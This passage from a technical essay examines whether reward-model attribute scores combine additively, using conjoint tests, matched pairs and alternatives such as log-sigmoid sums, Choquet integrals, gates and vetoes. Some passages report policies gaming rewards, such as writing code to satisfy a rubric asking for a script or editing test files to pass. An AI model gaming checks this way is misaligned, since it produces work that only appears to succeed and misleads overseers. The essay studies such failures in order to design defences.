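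If the judge is itself a language model, its choices need a check before anyone tests them for additivity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests models' choices for transitivity, completeness and four other conditions before estimating their attitude to risk, and finds that the models largely satisfy them. Ford and colleagues got worse results when they changed the form of the question, so it is safer to stick to one form. They also compared direct judgements of two options with the sum of judgements along a path between them, and this test carries over to Bradley–Terry rewards. If a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it should prefer A to C 84% of the time. If the true figure is far from that, no single reward fits the judge's choices, so there is no reward to split into attributes.

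The next step is to define the levels of each attribute, describing each level so that a rater can apply it without deciding how good the answer is. For the question about yesterday's rice, the levels of detail might be a bare "yes", a "yes" with reheating instructions, and a "yes" with instructions and times. The levels of harmlessness might be no warning about cooling, a vague warning, and a precise one. Two levels of each attribute are enough for the least demanding tests, but double cancellation needs three.

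Every prompt should have an answer in every cell of the grid. If the safe answers came from cooking questions and the dangerous ones from questions about poison, the developer couldn't separate the effect of danger from that of the question. This limits the check to prompts that allow both safe and unsafe answers, as the rice question does. Results from such prompts may not hold for algebra proofs, so a developer who uses one set of weights everywhere has to repeat the check on other kinds of prompt.

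A language model can write the versions, but it will change more than the developer asked for. When Reber and colleagues had answers rewritten to reverse their sentiment and then rewritten back, ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original distribution. It is therefore better to fill every cell with a rewritten answer than to leave the original in one, so that all the answers share the changes the rewriter tends to make.

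Some cells will stay empty because, for example, no answer can be harmless and also fully explain how to make a nerve agent. An answer forced into such a cell would be odd, and judges would react to the oddness. The linear program works on an incomplete grid, but its result then covers only the cells that have answers.

Separate raters should confirm the levels, because people who like an answer overall tend to rate it higher on everything (the halo effect). *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a suitable method for model judges. For each option, the method samples about 30 pairwise judgements on a single dimension, presents each pair in both orders, keeps only the judgements that agree across the two orders, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. Cao and colleagues found that using both orders matters. When they kept only judgements that stayed the same in both, all 171 pairs of model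 judges agreed more often about single attributes than about overall preference. With only one order, average agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on preference.

The same filter would distort the overall comparisons. Suppose a judge prefers A in both orders for 60% of pairs, prefers B in both orders for 15%, and changes its preference with the order for the remaining 25%. Dropping that 25% gives A a share of 80%, while counting each of those pairs as half a win for A gives 72.5%. Near-ties are part of the data here, so dropping them exaggerates the log-odds.

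### Matched pairs

The easiest tests use pairs of answers that differ in only one attribute. Suppose judges compare a detailed answer with a brief one 200 times when both warn about cooling, and another 200 times when both omit the warning. The detailed answer wins 80% of the comparisons with the warning and 70% of those without it.

The first thing to look for is a reversal, because it rules out every sum, whatever the scales and weights. There is none here, since detail wins both with and without the warning. If detail had won 60% of the comparisons with the warning and 40% of those without, each share would have been 2.8 standard errors from an even split, which is strong evidence of a reversal. A few hundred comparisons can therefore reveal the most serious kind of failure.

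Log-odds additivity requires the two shares to be equal. The gap in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 1.39 - 0.85 = 0.54$$

and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{200 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} + \frac{1}{200 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}} = 0.23$$

The gap is about 2.3 standard errors from zero. If detail had the same effect with and without the warning, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. Log-odds additivity therefore fails at the usual 5% level, but the order holds. The best-fitting sum predicts 75% in both cases, so training on it would favour detail too strongly in answers that lack the warning.

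The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08, which hardly matters, to 1.00, which matters a lot. Even the existence of such a gap is easy to miss. If the true shares are 80% and 70%, a study with 200 comparisons per cell has only a 63% chance of a significant result. Smaller gaps need far more data:

| True shares | Gap in log-odds | Comparisons per cell for an 80% chance of detection |
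|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 0.98 | 85 |
| 80% and 70% | 0.54 | 300 |
| 80% and 75% | 0.29 | 1,100 |

With 50 comparisons per cell, shares of 80% and 70% would lie only 1.15 standard errors apart, so a "pass" would be very weak evidence that the preferences are additive. To claim additivity, a developer should decide in advance how large a gap would be harmless and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is ±0.2 in log-odds and detail wins about 80% of the time, this takes about 1,200 comparisons per cell, even when the observed gap is zero.

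Because nobody knows the size of the gap in advance, a researcher may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once they are significant, but ordinary tests then give too many false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) adapts a method that permits this. It tracks a measure of evidence. If there is no effect, the measure's average is at most 1 whenever the researcher stops, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A researcher can therefore check after every response and reject the hypothesis of no effect as soon as the measure reaches 20. The guarantee is approximate in small samples. In common conjoint designs, studies often had a better than even chance of stopping early, and the average reduction in sample size often exceeded 25%. Researchers can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, which suits a developer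 who hopes to show that a gap is small.

The calculation so far assumes that all 200 comparisons are independent, but they are not if the same people make many of them. If each judge makes 20 comparisons, all in one of the two cells, and one person's judgements correlate at 0.05, the standard error rises by 40% and the gap of 0.54 is no longer significant. Having every judge work in both cells helps, because a personal taste for detail then largely cancels out of the gap. Molitor and colleagues treat respondents, rather than responses, as the independent units. A reward-model study should also treat prompts as independent units, because 200 votes on one pair of rice answers are mostly evidence about those two answers.

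### When the judges disagree

Reward models usually learn from many annotators at once, and pooling their votes can make additive preferences look incoherent. Take three answers with these levels:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every judge ranks the answers by a weighted sum of the attributes. A third of the judges give helpfulness a weight of 5 and the other attributes a weight of 1. Another third favour harmlessness in the same way, and the rest favour style. Yet two thirds prefer B to A, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer C to B. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no reward of any kind can represent them.

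Matched pairs avoid this problem. Let judge k have the additive reward fₖ + gₖ. When both answers have the same harmlessness x, the term gₖ(x) cancels for each judge separately, and the share of votes for a over b among K judges is on average

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\big(f_k(a) - f_k(b)\big)$$

Harmlessness does not appear on the right-hand side, so if every judge's preferences are additive in log-odds, the pooled share must be the same at every level of harmlessness, however much the judges disagree about the value of detail. In the marketing example, the car buyers' pooled choices among four cars suggested an interaction. But if all the buyers compare a red sports car with a white one, and then a red van with a white van, red gets 50% both times.

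The argument requires the same mix of judges and equally careful judging at each level. It also works for pairs that differ in two attributes and share a third, so developers can test joint independence on pooled votes, for instance with the sober and joking answers described earlier.

Equal shares don't prove that each judge's preferences are additive, though. If a missing warning makes detail more attractive to half the judges and less attractive to the other half, the two effects can cancel in the pooled share. Only repeated judgements from the same people would reveal this.

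### False signs of an interaction

A gap between matched pairs can also arise because the answers differ more in detail in one pair than in the other. Suppose the separate raters put the detailed answers 2.0 points above the brief ones when both carry the warning, but only 1.4 points above them when neither does. If preferences were additive and log-odds rose in proportion to these points, detailed answers preferred 80% of the time with the warning would be preferred about 72% of the time without it. Most of the drop to 70% would then reflect the smaller difference in detail, and the developer should rewrite the answers and repeat the test. The raters' points may contain a halo effect, so it helps to have them count something concrete, such as instructions.

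The order of presentation can create a gap too. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study of preferences about AI regulation, people chose the first of two proposals 55.8% of the time, a bias of 0.23 in log-odds. If the detailed answer always came first in one cell and second in the other, this bias alone would produce a gap of 0.47, nearly as large as the one in the rice example. Showing each answer first half the time in every cell prevents this.

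With more attributes, the number of tests becomes a problem. Three attributes with three levels each give 27 cells and 54 matched pairs of neighbouring levels. At 200 comparisons per pair, the study needs 10,800 comparisons, about a sixth as many as the individual answer ratings behind HelpSteer2. Each attribute has two steps, and each step occurs with nine combinations of the other attributes. Comparing those combinations two at a time for each step gives 216 possible gaps. Even if preferences were perfectly additive, about 11 of them would be significant at the 5% level.

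*Governing Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this difficulty. It tested for interactions among three attributes, and one pairwise interaction had a p-value of 0.03 in the model that also included the three-way term. The effect was small relative to the main effects. Even four independent tests with no real interactions would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The study also used linear regression on the choices, which tests whether effects add in probability. Effects that add in log-odds generally do not add in probability. For example, starting from a probability of 50%, one unit of log-odds adds 23 percentage points, but the next adds only 15.

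A single joint test avoids the many false alarms. In the study with 54 matched pairs, the developer would fit one share for each of the six steps and measure how far the 54 observed shares depart from them. If the comparisons are independent, this gives a chi-square statistic with 48 degrees of freedom, which should exceed 65 by chance only 5% of the time. If the same judges or prompts recur, resampling whole judges and prompts gives a better reference distribution. Ford and colleagues used such a test, with the set of questions fixed in advance, and reported the size of the inconsistency in dollars next to each p-value. Here, the natural measure of size is the gap in log-odds.

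### Testing the order of a whole grid

If log-odds additivity fails but no preference reverses, the next step is to check whether some rescaled sum still gets the order right. This requirement is weaker but harder to test, because the ordinal axioms apply to true preferences and have no theory of error, while a developer has only noisy votes. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) point out in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that a model with a built-in theory of error can use ordinary tests of fit. Their example is the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct test answer equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty.

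The linear program takes little compute to run on majority votes, but it treats every narrow majority as a real preference. In a 3×3 grid whose rows and columns are already in order, double cancellation depends on three comparisons between mixed answers. If the levels of both attributes are equally spaced, all three comparisons are exact ties, and the majorities are as random as coin tosses. Two of the eight possible results violate double cancellation, so a perfectly additive set of preferences would fail a quarter of the time, no matter how many votes were collected.

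A developer could instead count a violation only if all three majorities are statistically significant. If the true shares are 60%, 200 votes per comparison give each majority an 80% chance of reaching significance, so all three reach it about half the time. If the true shares are 55%, each comparison needs about 785 votes for the same 80% chance. Majorities pooled across judges can form cycles, so even a violation that meets this standard might come from disagreement between judges. The linear program is therefore best used to find which comparisons need more data, or to test a single judge.

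Order-restricted tests treat the votes as noisy. One can compare the answer in each cell with the same reference answer many times, then test whether the true win rates could follow the order the axioms require. According to Heck and Davis-Stober (2018), in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*, the usual theory of likelihood-ratio tests does not apply to such inequalities. That theory assumes that a restriction always worsens the fit, but an inequality leaves the fit unchanged if the observed rates already satisfy it. Davis-Stober developed a suitable classical test in 2009. The 2018 paper uses Bayesian methods and provides free software.

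The Bayesian method measures the evidence for a restriction with a Bayes factor, the ratio of the restriction's probability after seeing the data to its probability before. On a 3×3 grid, 36 of the 42 rankings that satisfy independence also fit a sum. If all rankings are equally likely beforehand, even perfect data can only raise the probability of additivity given independence from 86% to 100%, so the Bayes factor for additivity over independence alone can't exceed 1.17. On a 4×4 grid the limit is 3.6. Evidence against additivity has no such limit, so a small grid can refute a sum but provide little support for one.

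Heck and Davis-Stober also distinguish two reasons why choices vary. People may share one pattern of preference and make occasional errors, or they may have different patterns. If their patterns differ, the possible choice rates are all the averages of the permitted patterns. This is the right model for pooled annotators, but it can involve a very large number of inequalities, such as the 75,834 in one of the paper's examples, on random preferences.

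Psychologists who study school and ability tests have developed the most direct tests of the cancellation axioms, with people as the rows of the grid and test questions as the columns. *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods* (Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke, 2016) describes a method that George Karabatsos introduced in 2001. A computer draws thousands of sets of success rates that obey the required order, favouring those that fit the data, and simulates new data from each set. The axiom fails if the real data nearly always lie further from the ordered rates than the simulated data. Heene and colleagues test independence first, because testing double cancellation is pointless once independence has failed.

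Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, tried an improved version on simulated data and a reading test. The accompanying software, documented in Domingue's manual *ConjointChecks* (2024), needs only two tables, one with the number of trials in each cell and one with the number of successes. For a reward study, a success would be a win against the reference answer. The program checks 3×3 sections of the grid (a 5×5 grid has 100) and reports how often the observed rates fall outside the range the axioms allow.

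These methods need calibration before anyone relies on them. Heene and colleagues simulated 200 data sets from the Rasch model, whose true success rates satisfy independence by construction, and their version of Karabatsos's test rejected all 200. The simpler reading is that the test gave false alarms, though they suggest that the Rasch model may really be ordinal. Domingue's method found violations in 27% of its checks on Rasch data and in 28% on data that mixed two distinct abilities, so it could not tell them apart. In the manual's two real examples, the figures are about 9% and 4%. Because a percentage of violations means little without a baseline, one has to simulate additive preferences with the same grid and number of votes, run the same program on them, and see whether the real data have more violations.

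Another approach compares whole models. Scheiblechner, in *Additive conjoint isotonic probabilistic models (ADISOP)*, developed a model that requires additivity but doesn't specify the curve relating reward to choice. It sits between an ordinal model, which requires only independence, and the Rasch model, which requires log-odds additivity. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter, reports a 2026 study by Degobi and colleagues that generated data from the Rasch model in 45 designs and used several statistical criteria to select among the three models. The criteria often gave conflicting results, and for some long tests with yes-or-no questions they favored the ordinal model, although the truth was additive. The chapter advises against choosing by majority vote among the criteria and, like the results of Heene and colleagues, suggests simulating the conditions of the actual study.

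### Testing the heads' scales

The matched pairs also give a scale for checking each head's scores. Suppose people prefer a middling answer to an unhelpful one 60% of the time, and a very helpful answer to a middling one 77% of the time. In log-odds, the first step is worth 0.41 and the second 1.21. If the helpfulness head scores the three answers 1, 2 and 3, its steps are equal, and no weight can correct that because a weight multiplies both steps by the same amount.

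If a head's steps are proportional to the judges' log-odds, the test also gives the head's weight. If a helpfulness step is worth 1.4 in log-odds and raises the helpfulness score by 2 points, the weight is 0.7. If a harmlessness step is worth 1.0 in log-odds and raises the harmlessness score by half a point, the weight is 2. Both weighted scores are then in log-odds.

A head may also respond to attributes other than its own. In this invented example, the helpfulness head gives less credit for detail when the answer lacks a warning:

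| | Helpfulness head | Harmlessness head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, with warning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Detailed, with warning | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Brief, no warning | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Detailed, no warning | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Detail adds 2 points to the total with the warning and 1 point without it, so the reward contains an interaction between detail and harmlessness even though it is a plain sum of two scores. People may want that interaction. In the rice example, a total that favoured the detailed answer by 1.39 with the warning and by 0.85 without it would match the judges' log-odds exactly. The sum of the heads may therefore be fine even when preferences over attributes fail the test, as long as the differences in the total match the judges' log-odds.

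If the total already matches the preferences, the developer can keep it as it is. If preferences are additive but a head's steps are out of proportion, rescaling that head is enough. If only log-odds additivity fails, a rescaled sum may still be good enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but training on it will shift a policy by the wrong amounts. If the check finds a reversal, the developer needs different attributes or a different formula.

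### Predicting new comparisons

Developers can also test additivity on ordinary preference data, without writing a grid of answers. They fit three models to the same comparisons and see how well each predicts new ones. The first model is a weighted sum of the raw scores. The second passes each score through its own fitted curve before adding. The third is a neural network that can combine the scores in any way. If the second model predicts better than the first, that suggests a problem with the scales, and if the third predicts better still, that suggests interactions between the scores.

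Sprejer and colleagues ran nearly this comparison on 2,000 answers, a fifth of which they held back for testing:

| How the ten scores were combined | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.8% |
| Linear regression | 54.4% |
| Sum of fitted curves | 57.5% |
| Neural network | 57.8% |

The network did almost no better than the sum of curves. When the target was the average rating of all 14 personas, the sum of curves did slightly better, with 69.5% against 69.0%. This is some evidence that sums suffice for typical answers. The gain from curves over the linear regression is harder to interpret, because the regression apparently used only the average of the ten scores, while the sum of curves also weighted each score separately. Sprejer and colleagues got clearer evidence about scales by distorting the judges' scores without changing their order, for instance by making judges avoid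 the extremes. The variance explained by the plain average fell by up to 40%, while the fitted combinations remained fairly stable.

The personas were simulated, and harmlessness was among the scores that contributed least to the predictions. An interaction between detail and danger is hard to detect in a data set with few dangerous answers. Suppose the more detailed answer wins 60% of safe pairs and 40% of dangerous ones, and an additive model predicts 50% for both. If such pairs make up 2% of the test set, modeling the interaction raises overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. But a policy in training may produce far more dangerous answers than the test set contains.

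Accuracy can miss an interaction even when the relevant pairs are common. In the rice example, a sum that predicts 75% for both cells and a flexible model that predicts 80% and 70% always predict the same winner, so both are right 75% of the time. Log loss, which also scores the predicted probabilities, differs by about 1%. But with β at 0.5, a policy trained on the sum would ideally multiply the odds of detail by 9 in both cells, while one trained on the flexible model would multiply them by 16 in the first and 5.4 in the second. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for matched pairs, though it takes less work and covers more kinds of answer.

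### Is it enough to evaluate the trained model?

A developer could skip the check, train the model and find out whether people like its answers, which is what matters. The check cannot replace that evaluation. An axiom may fail only for answers that the trained model never writes, and a reward that passes every test can still be hard to learn from or omit an attribute, as the medical rubrics apparently did.

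A good result may hold only for one way of using the reward. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used several reward models both to train a small policy with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and to pick the best of up to 405 answers. They used a larger reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality. With the reward model GRM, quality rose during training but fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. With another, ODIN, quality fell during training and rose modestly with selection. Averaging an ordinary reward model with a separately trained attribute model worked well in training but did worse in selection than the ordinary model alone, which Zhang and colleagues blame on the weak attribute scores.

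An evaluation also needs a measure of quality that is independent of the sum, because the least accurate model had the highest sum in the mathematics experiment with rewards for format and length. Ford and colleagues add that good downstream performance does not show that the judgements behind it are consistent.

When the trained model turns out worse, the evaluation rarely shows why. Even the long series of retrained models in the medical experiments left the role of interactions unclear. A few hundred matched comparisons before training could have shown whether some pair of attributes reverses, and so whether there was any point in looking for better weights, though they would not have predicted how the model turned out.

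## What can replace the plain sum?

A plain sum can fail because the heads use the wrong scales or because they interact in ways that no change of scale removes. Several published rewards outperform the plain sum in experiments, but it often takes some algebra to see which of these problems each one solves.

### New scales for the same sum

The mildest change passes each head's score through its own increasing curve before adding:

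$$R = \sum_i f_i(r_i)$$

The developer can estimate the curves from matched pairs. For the head that scored three answers 1, 2 and 3, the judges' log-odds put the second answer 0.41 above the first and the third 1.21 above the second, so the curve should turn the head's scores into 0, 0.41 and 1.62. An attribute with five levels has only four such gaps to estimate, and the developer can still see how much each attribute contributes to an answer's total.

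*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives a curve from a goal instead, namely that an answer should be good on every attribute. Take one attribute, and let G be 1 if an answer is good on it. The target policy favours answers that the reference policy gives often and that are likely to be good:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(G = 1 \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

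Training on a reward u with a KL penalty ideally produces a policy proportional to π_ref exp(u/β). The two policies are the same if u is the logarithm of P(G = 1). The paper counts an answer as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, which has probability σ(r − r^ref) under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward for one attribute is therefore log σ(r − r^ref).

With several attributes, the reward should be the log-probability that an answer is good on all of them. The heads don't determine this probability, because each covers only one attribute. The paper therefore assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, judgements on different attributes are statistically independent. The probabilities then multiply, and their logarithms add:

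$$R = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This assumption fails if the judges who find a particular answer helpful are more likely than the other judges to find it harmless. If half the judges approve of an answer on each attribute, the formula assumes that 25% approve on both, but the actual share could be anything from 0 to 50%. The assumption is unrelated to independence of preferences, and it can hold even if helpfulness and correctness correlate across answers.

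The paper compares two answers. The first beats the reference 90% of the time on both attributes. The second beats it 45% of the time on one attribute and 99% of the time on the other. The raw log-odds add up to 4.4 in both cases, so a plain sum gives the two answers the same score. The log-sigmoid sum scores the balanced answer higher, because it is the log of the product of the win probabilities, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 1.8 times as large as 0.45 × 0.99.

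The curve limits how much a high score on one quality can offset a low score on another, but it doesn't prevent it. A term can never exceed zero, and it equals −0.69 when the answer matches the reference. If an answer matches the reference on style, better style can therefore add at most 0.69. An answer far below the reference on harmlessness loses almost a full point for each further point its harmlessness score drops. But the formula is still a sum, so it can't express the rule that detail helps safe answers and hurts dangerous ones.

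In the experiments, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 learned from separate reward heads for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both. The log-sigmoid sum outperformed the best of nine weighted sums, both in training and when picking the best of up to 191 finished answers. This measure is nearly the same as the goal the formula was designed for, so the result shows that the formula works as intended, but not that people's preferences have this shape.

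The method also needs a sensible reference for every prompt. With a single helpfulness head, setting the reference to zero for all prompts did worse than using the raw reward, which is unsurprising because a Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed zero. In the paper, two extra models predict the mean and spread of the head's scores for each prompt, and the reference is set from those. References also replace weights, because lowering an attribute's reference makes it easier to satisfy and shifts training towards the others.

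A study of drug molecules gives further evidence for this kind of reward. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained language models to edit a molecule so that its poor properties improve and its good ones stay within a narrow band. They rescaled each property with a sigmoid that equals 0.5 at the target, multiplying two sigmoids for a property with a band, and combined the results with a geometric mean. The table shows how often the Mistral-based model improved what it should while keeping the rest:

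| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% |
| Geometric mean of rescaled scores | 48.9% |

With the arithmetic mean, the edited molecules also drifted much further from the originals. The logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms, so the best reward in the table ranks molecules exactly as a log-sigmoid sum would, with the targets as reference values. An additive representation therefore exists, and the arithmetic mean failed because it used the wrong scales for the scores rather than because it added them. The table has no row for an arithmetic mean of the rescaled scores, so we can't tell how much the sigmoid alone would have helped.

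### Terms for particular interactions

When no rescaling removes an interaction, the smallest repair is an extra term for the pair of attributes involved:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, r_i r_j$$

Adding one such term fits the recipes and poisons example, which no sum could fit. Let d be 1 for a detailed answer and s be 1 for a safe one, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then 2 + s − d + 2ds gives 2 and 3 for the brief answers and 1 and 4 for the detailed ones, which match the ranks in that table. Matched pairs also determine the size of the term. In the rice example, the reward should include 0.85 for detail and another 0.54 for detail combined with a warning.

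ArmoRM's 19 heads would need 171 such terms, which is a reason to add them only where the check has found a gap. A product of scores may also have the wrong shape if the attributes have more than two levels. Generalised additive independence, which Fishburn proposed in 1967, allows any function of each chosen group of attributes:

$$U(x) = \sum_{S} u_S(x_S)$$

A group S can be a single attribute, a pair or a larger set. The condition for this form generalises additive independence. If two policies produce each combination of levels within each group as often as each other, they must have the same expected utility.

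Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, illustrate the need for a model more general than the plain sum with students marked out of 100 in mathematics, physics and languages. An examiner who cares about science might rank (40, 90, 60) above (40, 60, 90), because physics makes up for weak mathematics. When the mathematics mark is 80, the examiner is satisfied about science and ranks (80, 60, 90) above (80, 90, 60). Higher marks are always better, so independence holds, but joint independence fails.

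The terms are hard to interpret because different sets of terms can give the same total. Grabisch and Labreuche give a utility that rises with every attribute, yet splitting it one standard way produces a pair term that falls as either attribute improves. They prove that if the attributes have finitely many levels, higher levels are always better, and only single attributes and pairs have terms, the utility can be split so that every term is nonnegative and rises with its attributes. This also makes fitting practical. With five attributes at five levels each, requiring each term to rise, rather than only the total, reduces the number of constraints from 12,500 to 420.

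The 2-additive Choquet integral is a more economical formula, with one number per attribute and one per pair:

$$C(r) = \sum_i m_i r_i + \sum_{i<j} m_{ij} \min(r_i, r_j)$$

The numbers must add up to 1, and raising a score must never lower the total. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each get 0.2, and the pair gets the remaining 0.6. An answer that scores 0.9 on one attribute and 0.1 on the other gets 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.26, regardless of which attribute scores higher. An answer that scores 0.4 on both gets 0.4. The balanced answer beats both lopsided ones, which it could not do under any weighted sum of these scores. A negative number for a pair has the opposite effect and suits attributes that can substitute for each other.

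The formula can also reproduce the examiner's choices. It does so with values of 0.3 each for mathematics and physics and 0.2 for languages, and pair values of −0.1 for mathematics with physics, 0.2 for mathematics with languages and 0.1 for physics with languages. The totals are then 61 against 58 in the first choice and 73 against 76 in the second.

A Choquet integral limited to pairwise interactions has two free parameters for two attributes, since the third follows from the total, and 189 for nineteen reward heads. Allowing interactions among groups of every size would raise the count for nineteen heads to 524,286. The Choquet integral also needs comparable scores, because taking the minimum of two scores makes sense only if a helpfulness of 0.4 is really worse than a harmlessness of 0.5. Reward heads with different units must therefore first be put on a common scale. Grabisch and Labreuche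 note that generalised additive models don't need this. These models can also represent reversals, which a Choquet integral can't.

### Credit that depends on another attribute

Some attributes should earn nothing until another reaches a required level. A gate does this abruptly and a product does it gradually:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \mathbf{1}[r_1 \ge \tau]\sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{product}} = r_1 \times r_2$$

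In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) used a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. The gate sets the weighted sum to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more earn only partial credit. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than one rewarded only for its final answer, depending on the training data. But the gated model was also trained with rubrics and a specially trained judge, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the gate.

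A veto is a gate whose criterion forbids something. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests vetoes directly, adding them during training whenever a judge model detects the policy exploiting the rubric. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, the rubric asked only for "a script", and the policy wrote Python code. The judge compares the policy's best answer with a strong reference answer, then writes a criterion that rules out the exploit. The reward is the usual average, or zero if the answer violates any of these criteria.

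A 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, with the veto and 80.8 when the same kind of criteria were only included in the average. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, it scored 5.3 with the veto and 3.4 with the average. Under the average, the policy could make up for a violation by scoring higher on other criteria.

The veto also made the judge's mistakes more harmful. Without the reference answers, the judge's findings of exploitation agreed with human reviewers only 67.1% of the time, compared with 99.1% when it had them. The policy trained with that weaker judge scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 from ordinary rubric training without a veto, though it still did better than ordinary training on Arena-Hard.

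Two studies compare adding with multiplying. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reward code for passing tests and for resembling example solutions. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the resemblance and keeps learning to tell the examples from the policy's output. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them made little difference when the task was to fix bugs. It made a large difference on arithmetic puzzles in which the policy could cheat by editing the test file. Invented scores show why:

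| | Passes tests | Resemblance | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Edited test file | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Cheating earns two thirds as much reward as solving the puzzle when the scores are added, but almost none when they are multiplied. In bug fixing, small edits raise the resemblance score whether or not they fix the bug, and raising that score didn't conflict with passing the tests.

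The sum in this comparison gave both scores a weight of 1. Tripling the weight on resemblance would put the honest failure above the edited test file, 1.8 to 1.15. The product never ranks the honest failure higher. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies even a tiny lead, so if a group contains only cheats and honest failures, the cheats get a large positive advantage under the product too. Damani and colleagues report that cheating rose early in training before the discriminator learned to recognise it.

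The other comparison concerns length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, introduce Group Relative Reward Rescaling, which multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer:

$$\hat R = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. With α at 0.33, a correct answer of average length gets 0.75, one twice as long gets 0.60, and a wrong answer gets zero however short it is. Subtracting a length penalty instead quickly made answers short and lowered the task reward at every penalty strength tried. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the product solved 60.1% of 2024 AIME problems, using 7,923 tokens on average. Trained without a length term, it solved 57.1% and used 11,079 tokens.

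For right-or-wrong rewards, the product is equivalent to a gate that penalises length only in correct answers. The two differ when the reward is continuous, as with a reward model for chat. Li and colleagues tried gates that applied the length penalty only when the reward was above a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the policy earned less reward than with ordinary GRPO, and its answers became shorter than the untrained model's. They blame the sudden jump at the threshold.

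The jump can also score a worse answer above a better one. If the threshold is 0.5 and the penalty for a certain length is 0.1, an answer of that length with a quality of 0.48 scores 0.48, while one with a quality of 0.52 scores 0.42. The policy can therefore raise its score by lowering its quality. Neither a product nor a gate that withholds credit instead of a penalty has this flaw, so the experiment is evidence against gated penalties but not against all hard gates.

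### Minimum levels for the whole policy

A developer may want a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping harmlessness above a certain average. This is a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{harmless}}] \ge c$$

Safe RLHF (2023) used this kind of constraint, with separate models for helpfulness and harm. The usual way to enforce one is to train on r_help + λ r_harmless, raising λ while the policy is below the required harmlessness level and lowering λ when the policy exceeds it.

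At any point in training, this reward is still a weighted sum, so a constraint doesn't repair an interaction. The advantage of a constraint is that the developer chooses a level of harmlessness and training finds the weight, λ. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often. One scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the other scores 0.5 and 1. For an average harmlessness of 0.95, λ must be about 0.79 when β is 0.1 but only 0.65 when β is 0.05, so a weight chosen by hand would have to change with β to keep the same average.

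The policy in this example still gives the dangerous answer 5% of the time, which a constraint on the average allows. Anyone who needs every answer to meet the minimum has to use a gate. Choosing the threshold can also be hard. According to *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) set thresholds for individual rewards but had to query a ground truth to find them.

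### Criteria that presuppose others

Rubrics often contain criteria that make sense only if another one holds. Credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these links as a graph. Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw the graph once for each rubric, then adjusts the judge's scores before adding them:

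$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big), \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \hat q_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The judge's score for criterion i is p, and λ is the fraction of that score kept when the criterion that i depends on fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 when the prerequisite is weak, 0.2 when it is strong, and 0 when criterion i doesn't apply without it.

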